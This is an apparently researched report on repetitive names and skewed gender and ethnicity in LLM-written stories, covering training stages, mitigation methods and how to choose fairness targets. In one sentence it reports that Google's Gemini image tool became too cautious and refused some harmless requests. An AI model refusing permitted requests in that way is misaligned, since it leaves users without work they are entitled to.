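P(answer) is the answer's probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the liking for familiar text. If β is the strength of the penalty, the model that best satisfies both aims gives each answer a probability proportional to P(answer) × exp(reward / β). Substituting the reward gives

new probability ∝ P(answer)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

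When several answers are equally good, as with names for a surgeon, they differ only in the first factor. Any preference for familiar text makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gaps between probabilities as a lower temperature does.

Suppose a base model gives one name a probability of 4% and 48 other names 2% each, with α at 0.6.

| Penalty (β) | γ | Leading name | Each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
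| Before preference training | 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 8% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.12 | 6 | 57% | 0.9% |

With the weakest penalty, a name that began only two percentage points ahead of the others goes to more than half of the characters.

To test whether raters prefer familiar text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then measured how probable each answer was under a base model. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

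This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clumsy sentence is improbable and less helpful, so part of the estimated α may reflect a preference for good writing. The estimates are based on answers in general, not characters' names, and they use the average log-probability per token. The formula applies to a whole answer, so the estimates can't be put into it directly.

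The formula also preserves the order of equally good answers, so it can enlarge a lead but not create one. Mara is about seven times as common as Elara in the web fiction OLMo 3 was trained on, yet the model strongly favours Elara. Either Elara was already more common than Mara in text that follows a bare request for a story, or something else, such as supervised fine-tuning, put it ahead.

Human taste may also have little direct influence on OLMo 3. Its preference data includes pairs of answers judged by GPT models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Human raters' preference for familiar answers would affect those judgments only if the GPT models also rated familiar answers higher.

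### Where in training the variety disappears

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more than preference training did in Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, which suggests that preference training was not the main cause of its repetition. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of the model's poems at successive stages of training. Out of a maximum of 100%, the base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the version after DPO, the preference-training stage, 10.8%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed 24.6 points and DPO removed 10. DPO still cut the remaining diversity by about half, as expected if preference training contributes to repetition.

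Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of OLMo 3 built from the same base model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
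| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning examples generated by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Both went through the same sequence of training methods, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when the variety disappears. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version and recovered some of the variety that Think had lost.

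For creative writing, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. After full post-training, this fell to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. But a judging model preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions with only reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety, and the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. Developers therefore have a good reason to accept some repetition.

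Supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be either too uniform or too varied compared with a target, and that fine-tuning can correct both problems.

The effect of post-training can also be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should be equally likely. The models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. In some cases the gap between the scores was over 14, which means odds of more than a million to one at temperature 1 and about 1,100 to one at temperature 2. A gap that large would explain how Voss could ask for a software developer 100 times and get Marcus Chen every time.

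These studies measured poems, whole stories or choices from a list. The closest evidence on names is the fantasy test in *Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs*. The names from the post-trained Mistral Large were far more concentrated than those from most base models, but the test used a single sentence.

### Gender before and after post-training

Some researchers also attribute the high share of women in workplace stories to post-training. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote mostly about women, while 82.0% of the main characters were men in stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model without post-training.

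This comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models differ in almost everything else. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI released GPT-4o five years later and trained it on different text. GPT-2 XL also continues a request instead of following it, so the same prompt is a different task for each model. Any of these differences could affect the characters' gender.

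Gadhia and colleagues made a much better comparison by testing four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as in the base model, 2.77 times as high after DPO and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. If the base model made half of its characters women, the later versions would make about 70%, 73% and 76% of theirs women. The 95% intervals for the first and last ratios overlap (1.72 to 3.11 and 2.14 to 4.62), so it is unclear how much the later stages added.

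In nearly every occupation, OLMo 3's base model already wrote a larger share of women than the US workforce has, so post-training strengthened an existing lean. This contradicts the idea that base models write men and post-training replaces them with women. However, OLMo 3's base model may have learned from recent web pages that chatbots helped to write, which GPT-2 XL could not have done.

The three post-trained versions also all received the same prompts, with an instruction to write a narrative, while the base model received a description of the task followed by an opening such as "The carpenter is". Both kinds of prompt mentioned name, gender and ethnicity as details to fill in. Some of the jump after supervised fine-tuning could come from this change in wording.

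Gadhia and colleagues then searched the fine-tuning data for a cause of the shift. Words for women, such as "she" and "mother", were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither finding explains the shift. But the search may have missed some relevant data, because Karouzos and colleagues report that the Instruct version had already been fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples. As with Elara, total counts also don't show which gender follows an open request for a story.

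Preference data are not an obvious cause either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, the programs that score answers during preference training. The models' training data partly overlapped, yet some models favoured sentences about women and others favoured sentences about men. The paper concludes that which gender a model favours depends largely on the individual training run. The test used short sentences about occupations, so a reward model could still favour women in stories.

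Post-training seems to change stereotypes less than it changes the number of women. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared an earlier OLMo model with its pretraining text. Gadhia and colleagues report that the comparison showed the base model exaggerated that text's links between gender and occupation, and that instruction tuning reduced the imbalance but left the stereotypes in place.

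*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at several stages of training by comparing the probabilities it gave to a more and a less stereotypical sentence. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The gender score was 0.647 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.659 after DPO and between 0.647 and 0.656 during reinforcement learning.

### Where a model settles the gender

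Researchers can also look inside an open model to find where it sets a character's gender. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had an earlier OLMo model generate 1,000 descriptions of invented patients for each illness. Women made up 94% of the invented patients with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76% in US studies, and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, compared with about 64%.

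A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and saved the activations for "Male". Then, while the model processed a request for a patient description, they replaced its activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones, a technique called *activation patching*.

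Inserting the activations worked best at layer 18, at the last token of the illness's name. At normal strength, they did not reliably change the patient's gender. When the researchers multiplied them by two or more, every patient with either illness became a man. In one example, Ms. Sarah Johnson became Mr. John Smith and still had multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and diabetes.

The name in that example resulted from a change the researchers made before the model had written any of the description. A character's gender can therefore be set before the name, at least when the prompt contains a word with a strong association. Activations from "prostate cancer" had a similar effect outside medicine. When the researchers inserted them into sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar workers, "she" changed to a male reference in 25 of 26 cases, and a stronger version changed the last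 one.

Race was harder to change than gender. It depended on early and middle layers and on several tokens, and replacing a single layer had less effect. Replacing neighbouring layers together worked better.

These experiments show that the activations at layer 18 can control gender, but not that the model normally determines gender only there. The researchers had to double the activations' strength, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry the information. They also tested only a post-trained model and prompted it for demographic details. Repeating the test on the base model, with a surgeon instead of a patient, would show whether the same mechanism existed before post-training.

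### What a default reveals at each stage

A base model's default is the closest thing to a prior learned from pretraining text, but it applies only to the prompt's wording. For example, a base model could favour Elara after "Write a story" if the name is common after those words, even if it is rare on the web overall. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found biased choices in 17.8% of its tests of OLMo 3 after pretraining, and classed more than half of them as deep. The total rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and continued to rise in later training, mainly through shallow biases. Deep biases, the more robust kind, thus seem to come largely from pretraining.

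After supervised fine-tuning, a model's defaults also reflect the example answers it was trained on. Other models wrote many of the example answers for OLMo 3, so a name it uses often could come from a model whose training data are secret, just as other models got the name Elena Rodriguez from Claude.

After preference training, the size of a default is a poor measure of how strong the tendency was originally. In the numerical example, a name used for 57% of the characters began at 4%, and with a different penalty it would have ended at 8%. Training may preserve the names' ranking better than their shares, but only if raters don't favour one of the names for some other reason.

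This tracing depends on models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, which in practice mostly means OLMo. Outsiders can test only the finished versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. When Claude names a software developer Marcus Chen, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the name came from web text, another model's examples or preference training.

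## Experiments in changing the defaults

People can try to change a default without knowing where it came from. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected their 44,782 stories mainly to compare eight strategies for naming characters on the same 20 models. One strategy gave no instruction about names, and the other seven were meant to reduce repetition. None of the seven requires retraining a model or seeing its token probabilities, so they can also be used with commercial models.

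### Instructions and ban lists

Asking a model to avoid clichéd names did not help. The collision probability, the chance that two characters share a name, rose in 13 of the 20 models and by 1.1 percentage points on average, though the 95% interval (−0.5 to +2.6) includes zero. One likely reason is that a single conversation contains no record of how often the model has used a name like Elara in others.

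Giving each model a list of its own 20 most common names to avoid worked better, but new favourites appeared. Gemma 3 27B had used Tiber for 68 characters. With the list, it used Hemlock for 44 and Fitzwilliam for 36. Ministral 3 14B went from using Elias 30 times to using Veyra 42 times.

To measure this displacement, the researchers split the collision probability into the part from names that made up at least 2% of a model's characters before any intervention and the part from all other names. The ban list cut the first part from 7.0% to 0.2%, while the second rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, so new favourites cancelled a little under a fifth of the improvement on average.

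Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. It seldom named characters until it received the ban list, and then it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine in about 200 stories. Its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

| Strategy | Change in collision probability | Most common name's share | English names in the US birth register | Tokens used, relative to no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
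| No instruction | | 20.9% | 52.2% | 1.0 |
| Avoid clichéd names | +1.1 points | 22.8% | 45.6% | Not reported |
| Ban the top 20 names | −5.1 points | 7.9% | 20.2% | 1.3 |
| Write with placeholders, then name | −4.3 points | 10.2% | 39.1% | 3.0 |
| Reviewer checks names | −6.0 points | 5.0% | 37.7% | 2.8 |
| Speculative naming, strict version | −6.7 points | 2.6% | 43.7% | 3.3 |

The ban list also made the names much less realistic. In German, the share of names found in the birth register fell from 42.7% to 8.7%. A demographic count based on the US register would miss about four in five of the English names.

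### Speculative naming

The researchers' own strategy, which they call *speculative naming*, reduced repetition the most. The model first writes the story with placeholders instead of names. It then proposes five sets of names for the characters and gives a probability for each.

Software gives every proposed name a score, which is the larger of two shares. One is the name's share of characters in stories the model wrote earlier without instructions, and the other is its share in the current run. The second share counts only once the run has more than 50 named characters. The score of a set, s_i, is the sum of its names' scores. If p_i is the probability the model stated for the set, the software chooses it with probability

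P(set i) = p_i exp(−λ s_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(−λ s_j)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for repetition. When it is zero, the choice of names depends only on the model's stated probabilities. After choosing a set of names, the software puts them into the story and adds them to the running count.

Suppose a story has a surgeon and an assistant, and λ is 10. The figures below are invented.

| Surgeon and assistant | Stated probability | Scores | Total score | Chance of selection |
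|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara and Leo | 40% | 0.180, 0.080 | 0.260 | 6% |
| Mara and David | 25% | 0.050, 0.005 | 0.055 | 29% |
| Helen and Kenji | 15% | 0.010, 0.000 | 0.010 | 27% |
| Priya and Tom | 12% | 0.004, 0.006 | 0.010 | 22% |
| Ruth and Omar | 8% | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000 | 16% |

For Elara and Leo, the numerator is 0.40 × exp(−2.6), or about 0.030. The five numerators add up to 0.498, so the chance is 6%, compared with 40% in the model's output.

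The strict version in the comparison makes no random choices. It rejects any set containing a name that scores 0.02 or more, then takes the remaining set with the highest stated probability. Here it would reject the sets with Elara and Mara and choose Helen and Kenji. If two of the 200 characters so far were called Helen, this choice would make it three of 202. After two more Helens in stories with two characters each, the name's share would be 5 in 206, or 2.4%, and the software would start rejecting sets with Helen too. If every set contains an overused name, the software takes the set with the lowest total score.

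The strict version cut the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%, a reduction of 95%. Most of this came from having the model propose several sets with probabilities, since the reduction was already 89% when λ was zero and repetition carried no penalty. But without the penalty, Elara remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, given to 9% to 12% of characters, and it lost that position only when the software penalised repeated names.

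The 95% figure depends on counting full names. Between 39% and 43% of the names from speculative naming include a surname, compared with 3% to 5% in ordinary stories. In the strict version, the three most common names from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. The paper first says the scores are based on first names, but its list of limitations says full names, which would explain why the scores don't reflect how often Kaelen was repeated.

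The collision probability is 1.0% when only first names are counted. Few of the ordinary names include surnames, so the starting point should still be about 7%, which makes the reduction roughly 86%. That reduction is still large, but 1.0% is hardly better than the 1.1% from the reviewer strategy, in which a second step checks the names against a database and requests a rewrite if one is overused. The reviewer strategy used fewer tokens on average, though the number varied from 470 to 16,885 per story.

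A small test with readers was inconclusive. The paper's first author and two students compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced each one. Twelve pairs set the strict version against ordinary stories. The majority found the strict version's names more natural in six pairs and the ordinary names more natural in two, and the other four were tied. The majority also judged the ordinary stories more creative in seven of the ten pairs that were not tied. Neither result was statistically significant, and with only eight untied pairs on names, even a 7–1 split would not have been. Readers preferred the reviewer's stories to ordinary ones in eight of nine untied pairs, which was the only significant result. The test asked three questions about each of three comparisons, so one such result could easily be chance.

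### More names, same groups

None of these strategies sets the gender or ethnicity of the characters. The scoring formula for speculative naming has no term for either, so it would not stop a model from giving all its surgeons men's names.

Replacing a favourite name such as Elara with other names can still change the mix of characters' genders and ethnicities by accident. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not report the characters' gender or ethnicity, but they published their data, so other researchers could check for such a change.

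### Asking for a balanced cast

The most direct way to change the mix of characters is to ask for a different one. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*. They requested 24 very short stories at a time, each set about people in one of 25 occupational groups. They aimed for equal numbers of women and men, and equal shares of characters of European, African, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific descent.

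The researchers compared three prompts. The first, plain prompt asked for stories in which the characters "have an ethnicity and gender", so even this prompt drew attention to both. The second added a request for an equal and balanced mix. For the third, the researchers counted the characters produced by the plain prompt, showed the model the result and asked it to explain the pattern. Claude, for example, attributed its many White and Asian managers to Western media and literature. The researchers then included the model's explanation in a new request for balanced stories.

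Such an explanation isn't good evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account without access to its training data. The researchers treat the explanations as text that may be useful, not as a record of reasoning. The table shows how many of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
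| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Adding the explanation helped only Claude, but the other two models did better when asked for balance alone. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more women than men in every group where the explanation did not produce an even split.

These results probably don't apply to people who ask for one story at a time. If each character's gender were an independent coin toss, only 16% of batches would have exactly 12 women and 12 men. Even with the plain prompt, the share was at least twice that, so the models were apparently balancing the characters within each batch, which they can't do across separate conversations.

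The explanations seemed more useful for combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. Each of the eight combinations had a target share of 12.5%. With the simple request for balance, Claude's most common combination had 1.8 times its target share and its rarest had half. With the explanation, they had 1.3 and 0.7 times the target. Llama improved by a similar amount. GPT-4 Turbo improved less, with its most common combination falling from 2.0 to 1.8 times the target and its rarest barely changing.

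However, the prompt with the explanation also included a request for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the simpler prompt lacked. That phrase alone could account for the better mix. A fairer test would use the same request with and without the explanation. It would also be useful to test giving the model only the counts, since telling it that it had written too few Hispanic characters might be enough to improve the mix.

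### Training towards a chosen share

Fine-tuning can precisely control how often a model chooses each gender when it has to state a person's gender, but so far it has hardly changed the gender split in stories. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, trained four small open models from the Qwen and Llama families on prompts about 39 occupations in the UK and US. The target was an even gender split in some tests and the real workforce's split in others.

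Their method adds a *steering token* for each gender, which comes before the answer. One part of the training adjusts the probabilities of these tokens to match the target. It does so by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ target share × log(target share / model's probability)

When the target is 50% women, D is 0.51 if the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, 0.02 if it gives them 60% and 40%, and zero if it gives them 50% each. The training also rewards answers that match the token, so that a story after the female token is about a woman. When someone uses the model, the software draws a token at random and the model continues from that token.

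The researchers compared this with simpler methods by running each prompt 100 times. The table gives the average distance from 50% women in US occupations, calculated here as a mean over the four models. The worst possible result is 50 points, when everyone in an occupation has the same gender.

| Method | Asked for the gender directly | Asked for a story |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31 points | 35 points |
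| Target stated in the prompt | 30 points | 32 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced examples | 7 points | 35 points |
| Preference training (DPO) | 50 points | 33 points |
| Steering tokens | 7 points | 35 points |

Stating the target barely helped. A model that answers one prompt at a time can't check whether half of its other answers were about women. DPO made the direct answers all the same even though the target was an even split, which fits the evidence that preference training can turn a small lead into a very large one.

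For direct answers, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as steering tokens on this target, but steering tokens did better on average across all the targets tested. In the stories, no method changed the gender mix much. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer text. But steering tokens can affect stories, since they brought the mix of positive, negative and neutral stories closer to its target in all four models. Larger models might respond differently.

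Software can make the random choice and state the result in the prompt, instead of relying on the model's own probabilities. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, did this for images. The user declares a target, such as equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, and a language model rewrites "a doctor" into a separate prompt for each group. The system then generates images from these prompts in the target proportions. In tests with 36 prompts and four image models, skin tones moved in the intended direction without retraining.

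The same approach should work for a character's gender in stories. If an application adds "the surgeon is a woman" to a random half of its requests and the model follows the instruction, about half of the surgeons will be women. Ethnicity is harder, because a model told that a surgeon is Nigerian may write a story about being Nigerian. Giving the surgeon a Nigerian name instead might avoid this, but the name will also have other associations, such as class.

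Each of these methods needs a target, and Zheng and colleagues object that studies usually supply one without justifying it.

### When the request has already settled the matter

A correction to the defaults in Google's Gemini app went wrong in February 2024. The app's new image generator produced racially diverse groups when people asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added people who were not White to pictures of the US Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, 2024). Google paused the generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

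The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The post does not explain how the tuning worked, so it's unclear whether the fault came from training, hidden changes to the prompts or both.

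A request for a person walking a dog leaves ethnicity *unspecified*, because no detail suggests one. Ethnicity is *implied* for a German soldier in 1943, since the time, place and role make it nearly certain without any mention of race. A correction that looks only for explicit words such as "Black" or "White" would treat ethnicity as unspecified in both cases.

Other image generators had the same problem. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built a test from 756 groups of people in historical events. With no request for diversity, DALL-E 3's images showed an average of about 1.3 more racial groups than were actually involved. Adding a request for diversity raised the excess to between 2.0 and 2.2. One of the two requests tested asked for diversity only if people of any race could have had the role, but it did no better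 than the unconditional one.

The researchers then had a language model look up the history on Wikipedia and add the facts to the prompt. The excess fell to about 1.0, lower than with no diversity request. These figures rely on software that estimates race from generated faces, so the changes are more informative than the exact levels. The results suggest a system can preserve implied traits if it checks for them before generating anything.

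Standard fairness tests would often miss this kind of error. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as unfair. They built a set of 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently, and found that telling models to avoid bias can make them worse at recognising when a distinction is appropriate.

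Models may do better if they first decide whether a group difference matters and only then answer the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten models in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, and it gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But that score covers only questions where a difference does matter, so a model that treated group differences as relevant to every question would also do well. Giving the models the correct first decision did not always improve their final answers. The questions were multiple choice, and nobody in these studies tested the approach on stories.

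For a story generator, the first step would be to decide whether the request leaves the trait open. The hard cases lie between the dog walker and the German soldier. "A surgeon in Lagos" makes a Nigerian character very likely but doesn't exclude an Indian one, and it leaves gender open. Fiction also allows departures from history, so a user who asks for a female surgeon in Nelson's navy should get one.

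### Who can apply each remedy

The most reliable remedy for a single story is for the user to specify the character's name, gender or background in the prompt, but the user has to notice that there is a choice to make. Vague requests for variety are a poor substitute. In the Indian study, most of the characters were still Hindu after requests for a different story. A user can also ask for five names with probabilities and pick one at random. But one user can't see how often the same name appears in other people's stories.

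A company that builds an application on a model can see the model's defaults across all its customers' output. If it makes reading passages for schools, for example, it can keep a running count of the names used and apply speculative naming, which takes about three times as many tokens as usual. It can also draw each character's gender at random before sending the prompt. None of this requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the company has to check first for traits the prompt states or implies, or it will repeat Google's mistake of overriding them.

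Fine-tuning requires a model's weights, so usually only the developer can fine-tune a closed model, while anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open one. The comparison by Mozo Quesada and colleagues included a version of Gemma 3 27B that other researchers had trained to avoid overused names and phrases. The retrained version's collision probability was 4.4%, about half that of the original, but Tiber was still its most common name.

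When a developer changes a default, the change and any mistakes in it affect everyone, including people who never noticed the old default. A novelist and a researcher simulating a real workforce have different needs, but both would get the same new default unless they overrode it.

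## What the generated population should be compared with

Zheng and colleagues asked six current models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Women made up between 77% and 100% of the characters, depending on the model. Sampling error can't explain these majorities, since even 23 women in 30 gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 88%. Whether the results are a success or a failure depends on what the share should be, which can't be learned by counting more characters. It could be 33.0%, women's share of chief executive jobs in the US, 49.8%, their share of US residents, or 50%, for equal numbers of women and men. There may also be no right figure, because the executives are invented.

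A *comparator* is any distribution that researchers measure a model's output against. A *target* is a comparator that someone has justified as the standard for a stated use. The image system that Nizam and Davis built illustrates the difference. Its users can ask for equal shares, real statistics or a mix of their own. If they want statistics, a language model looks them up and reports its sources and its confidence. When it finds nothing reliable, as for "a smiling person", the system aims for equal shares of six skin types. The system makes the choice of distribution visible, but Nizam and Davis deliberately leave open which target is correct.

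### Measuring the distance

Subtracting percentages works for two groups, but comparing eight ethnic groups at once requires a single number. Zheng and colleagues use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If P is the set of shares in the stories, Q is the comparator and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_i log₂(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log₂(Q_i / M_i)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no group in common. Suppose a model makes 90% of its chief executives women. If they are compared with US residents, M, the average of the two sets' shares, is 69.9% women and 30.1% men. The two sums are 0.169 and 0.127, and their average, the divergence, is about 0.15. The same calculation with current chief executives gives 0.27.

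| Women among the generated executives | Compared with residents (49.8%) | Compared with equal shares (50%) | Compared with current executives (33.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

A model at 77% therefore scores about as badly against current executives as a model at 90% does against residents. The score also doesn't show whether a model generates too many women or too few. A model that makes 40% of its characters women has too many compared with current executives and too few compared with residents, but both comparisons give a small positive number.

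The square root of the divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, so switching comparators can change it by at most the distance between the two comparators. Between residents and current executives, that distance is 0.145. For the model at 90%, the square root rises from 0.385 to 0.519, a change of 0.134, which is close to the maximum.

### Four commitments and two further premises

Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who sets a target makes four commitments, and that each needs a defence.

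In one account, the stories distribute the possibility of being imagined as, say, a chief executive. They are meant as ordinary portrayals of a present-day society, rather than as historical reconstructions, writing for a particular audience or simulations of a workforce. Each main character counts once.

The evaluator also has to name the population whose representation counts, state what makes someone a member, and explain why membership matters for this use. Zheng and colleagues choose the residents of the place named in the prompt, because the prompt sets the character in that society. They present this choice as a premise that others may reject, since the words "in the United States" don't prove that residents are the right population.

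Naming a population doesn't fix how much weight each member gets. Zheng and colleagues give everyone the same weight, w, unless someone can defend a reason not to. If N_a of the N residents belong to group a, the group's target share is

wN_a / wN = N_a / N

which is simply its share of the population. The role doesn't appear in the formula, so the target is the same for chief executives and cleaners.

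Finally, the evaluator needs data. Zheng and colleagues studied 12 places and found usable figures on religion for 11, on sexual orientation for six and on race or ethnicity for only five. They set no target where the figures were missing. The sources also cover different age groups. Some of the figures on sexual orientation come from surveys of adults, while a census counts children too.

These commitments produce a target, but distance from that target counts as unfairness only if two more premises hold. The first is that unfairness in a set of characters *is* distance from a fully justified target. Someone who cares mainly about groups that never appear could reject this premise and rank the same models differently.

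The second premise is that the measured distance is close to the distance that matters. This requires 30 stories to represent the model's long-run output, a census to represent the public, and the few options that Zheng and colleagues examined to represent every target someone could justify. More stories help only with the first requirement. Zheng and colleagues accept that the last is unresolved, so their scores measure distance from one defended target and don't establish whether the model is fair.

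### Today's workers or all residents

Most studies of occupations compare characters with the present workforce, including those that found women overrepresented. This comparison is useful because readers may take stories as evidence of who does a job. If nearly every fictional chief executive is a woman, readers could conclude that a barrier to women has gone, when two-thirds of real chief executives are men. For a similar reason, van der Linden and colleagues count overrepresentation among the possible harms, and mention "diversity washing", which signals inclusion without reflecting real proportions.

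The objection is that a workforce results from schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and a single percentage can't separate their effects. Zheng and colleagues borrow a model by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi in which differences between groups can arise when people develop their abilities, when others measure those abilities, and when employers make decisions. Fiction that matches the 33.0% figure reproduces the effects of all three stages.

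van der Linden and colleagues use labour statistics themselves, but as a description and not an ideal, and they warn that matching the statistics can make inequality seem natural. They also cite research in which people who did not see themselves in a profession were less likely to imagine a career in it. Fiction that copies the workforce could then help to preserve it. Zheng and colleagues would accept the workforce as a target only if someone had stated and defended the aim of reproducing it.

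Comparing with all residents avoids this problem, because everyone counts equally, whether or not they hold the job. But the place named in a prompt may only be the story's setting, and a population that includes young children is an odd standard for surgeons. Small groups would also rarely appear. American Indians and Alaska Natives are 0.68% of US residents in the census figures that Zheng and colleagues use, so a model that matched this share exactly would leave them out of about half of all sets of 100 stories.

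The choice between residents and workers matters most for individual jobs. Zheng and colleagues compared the gender of characters in US stories about six roles with both groups. Switching from residents to workers raised the average divergence by only 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the model, but the typical change for a single role was 0.14 to 0.17. A set of all-female nurses and a set of all-female engineers are equally far from the gender balance of residents, but the nurses are fairly close to the real workforce and the engineers are far from it.

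### Equal shares and guaranteed minimums

Giving every category an equal share of characters would leave no group a minority in fiction, and it requires no population data. The result would be close to the resident population for women and men, but very different for other traits. The figures for Egypt, for example, have seven religious categories, so each would get about 14% of the characters, although about 95% of Egyptians are Muslim.

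Equal shares also depend on how the population is divided into groups. The census for England and Wales has five broad ethnic groups, so equal shares would make 20% of characters Asian. If the census office split that group into South Asian and East Asian, two of the six groups would be Asian and their combined share would rise to 33%, although the population had not changed. If each person has equal weight instead, splitting a group leaves its total share unchanged. This is a strong reason to give equal weight to people rather than categories, at least where the categories are a statistical convenience.

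A more modest aim is to guarantee every group a minimum share. This addresses the weakness of the resident target by preventing small groups from vanishing, but it doesn't determine the other shares. The table shows two ways to apply a 5% minimum to the US census categories. The four smallest groups are American Indians and Alaska Natives, Pacific Islanders, people of some other race, and people of two or more races.

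| Group | Share of residents | Minimum, with all larger groups giving up characters | Minimum, with only White characters giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.8% | 48.9% | 43.3% |
| Hispanic | 18.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Black | 12.1% | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| Asian | 5.9% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Four smallest groups together | 5.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

A minimum share of characters for small groups makes Black and Hispanic characters rarer if the shares of all larger groups shrink in proportion to their size. Anyone who proposes a minimum has to say which groups it covers, how large it is and which groups' shares it reduces.

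The same applies to targets that deliberately favour groups with a history of exclusion. Such a target multiplies each group's population share by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A group that is 10% of the population and has a weight of three gets 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, if everyone else has a weight of one. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose such targets, but they point out that "increase minority visibility" doesn't specify the weights. A group's size is a poor guide to its weight, because a small group can be powerful and a large one excluded.

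### Readers, past fiction and the case for no target

Some writing has a known audience. A publisher of school reading books might want pupils to find people like themselves in the stories, so the pupils' backgrounds would be a better standard than the census. But a model's developer rarely knows who will read a story, and the language of the prompt doesn't identify the readers, since people all over the world write prompts in English. Also, in a school where nearly all the pupils are White, matching the characters to the pupils would leave almost no characters of other ethnicities in their books.

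Comparing generated stories with existing fiction helps show what a model adds, as when researchers count how much more often the name Elias appears in generated stories than in novels. Existing fiction also reflects what readers of a genre expect. But a model that aimed to match it would repeat its omissions. The people who wrote stories for Beguš made most of their human characters men, and few people would want a model to aim for that. Zheng and colleagues note that census figures and a tally of past portrayals can cover the same public, but that using the tally needs a separate justification because it records how writers treated that public.

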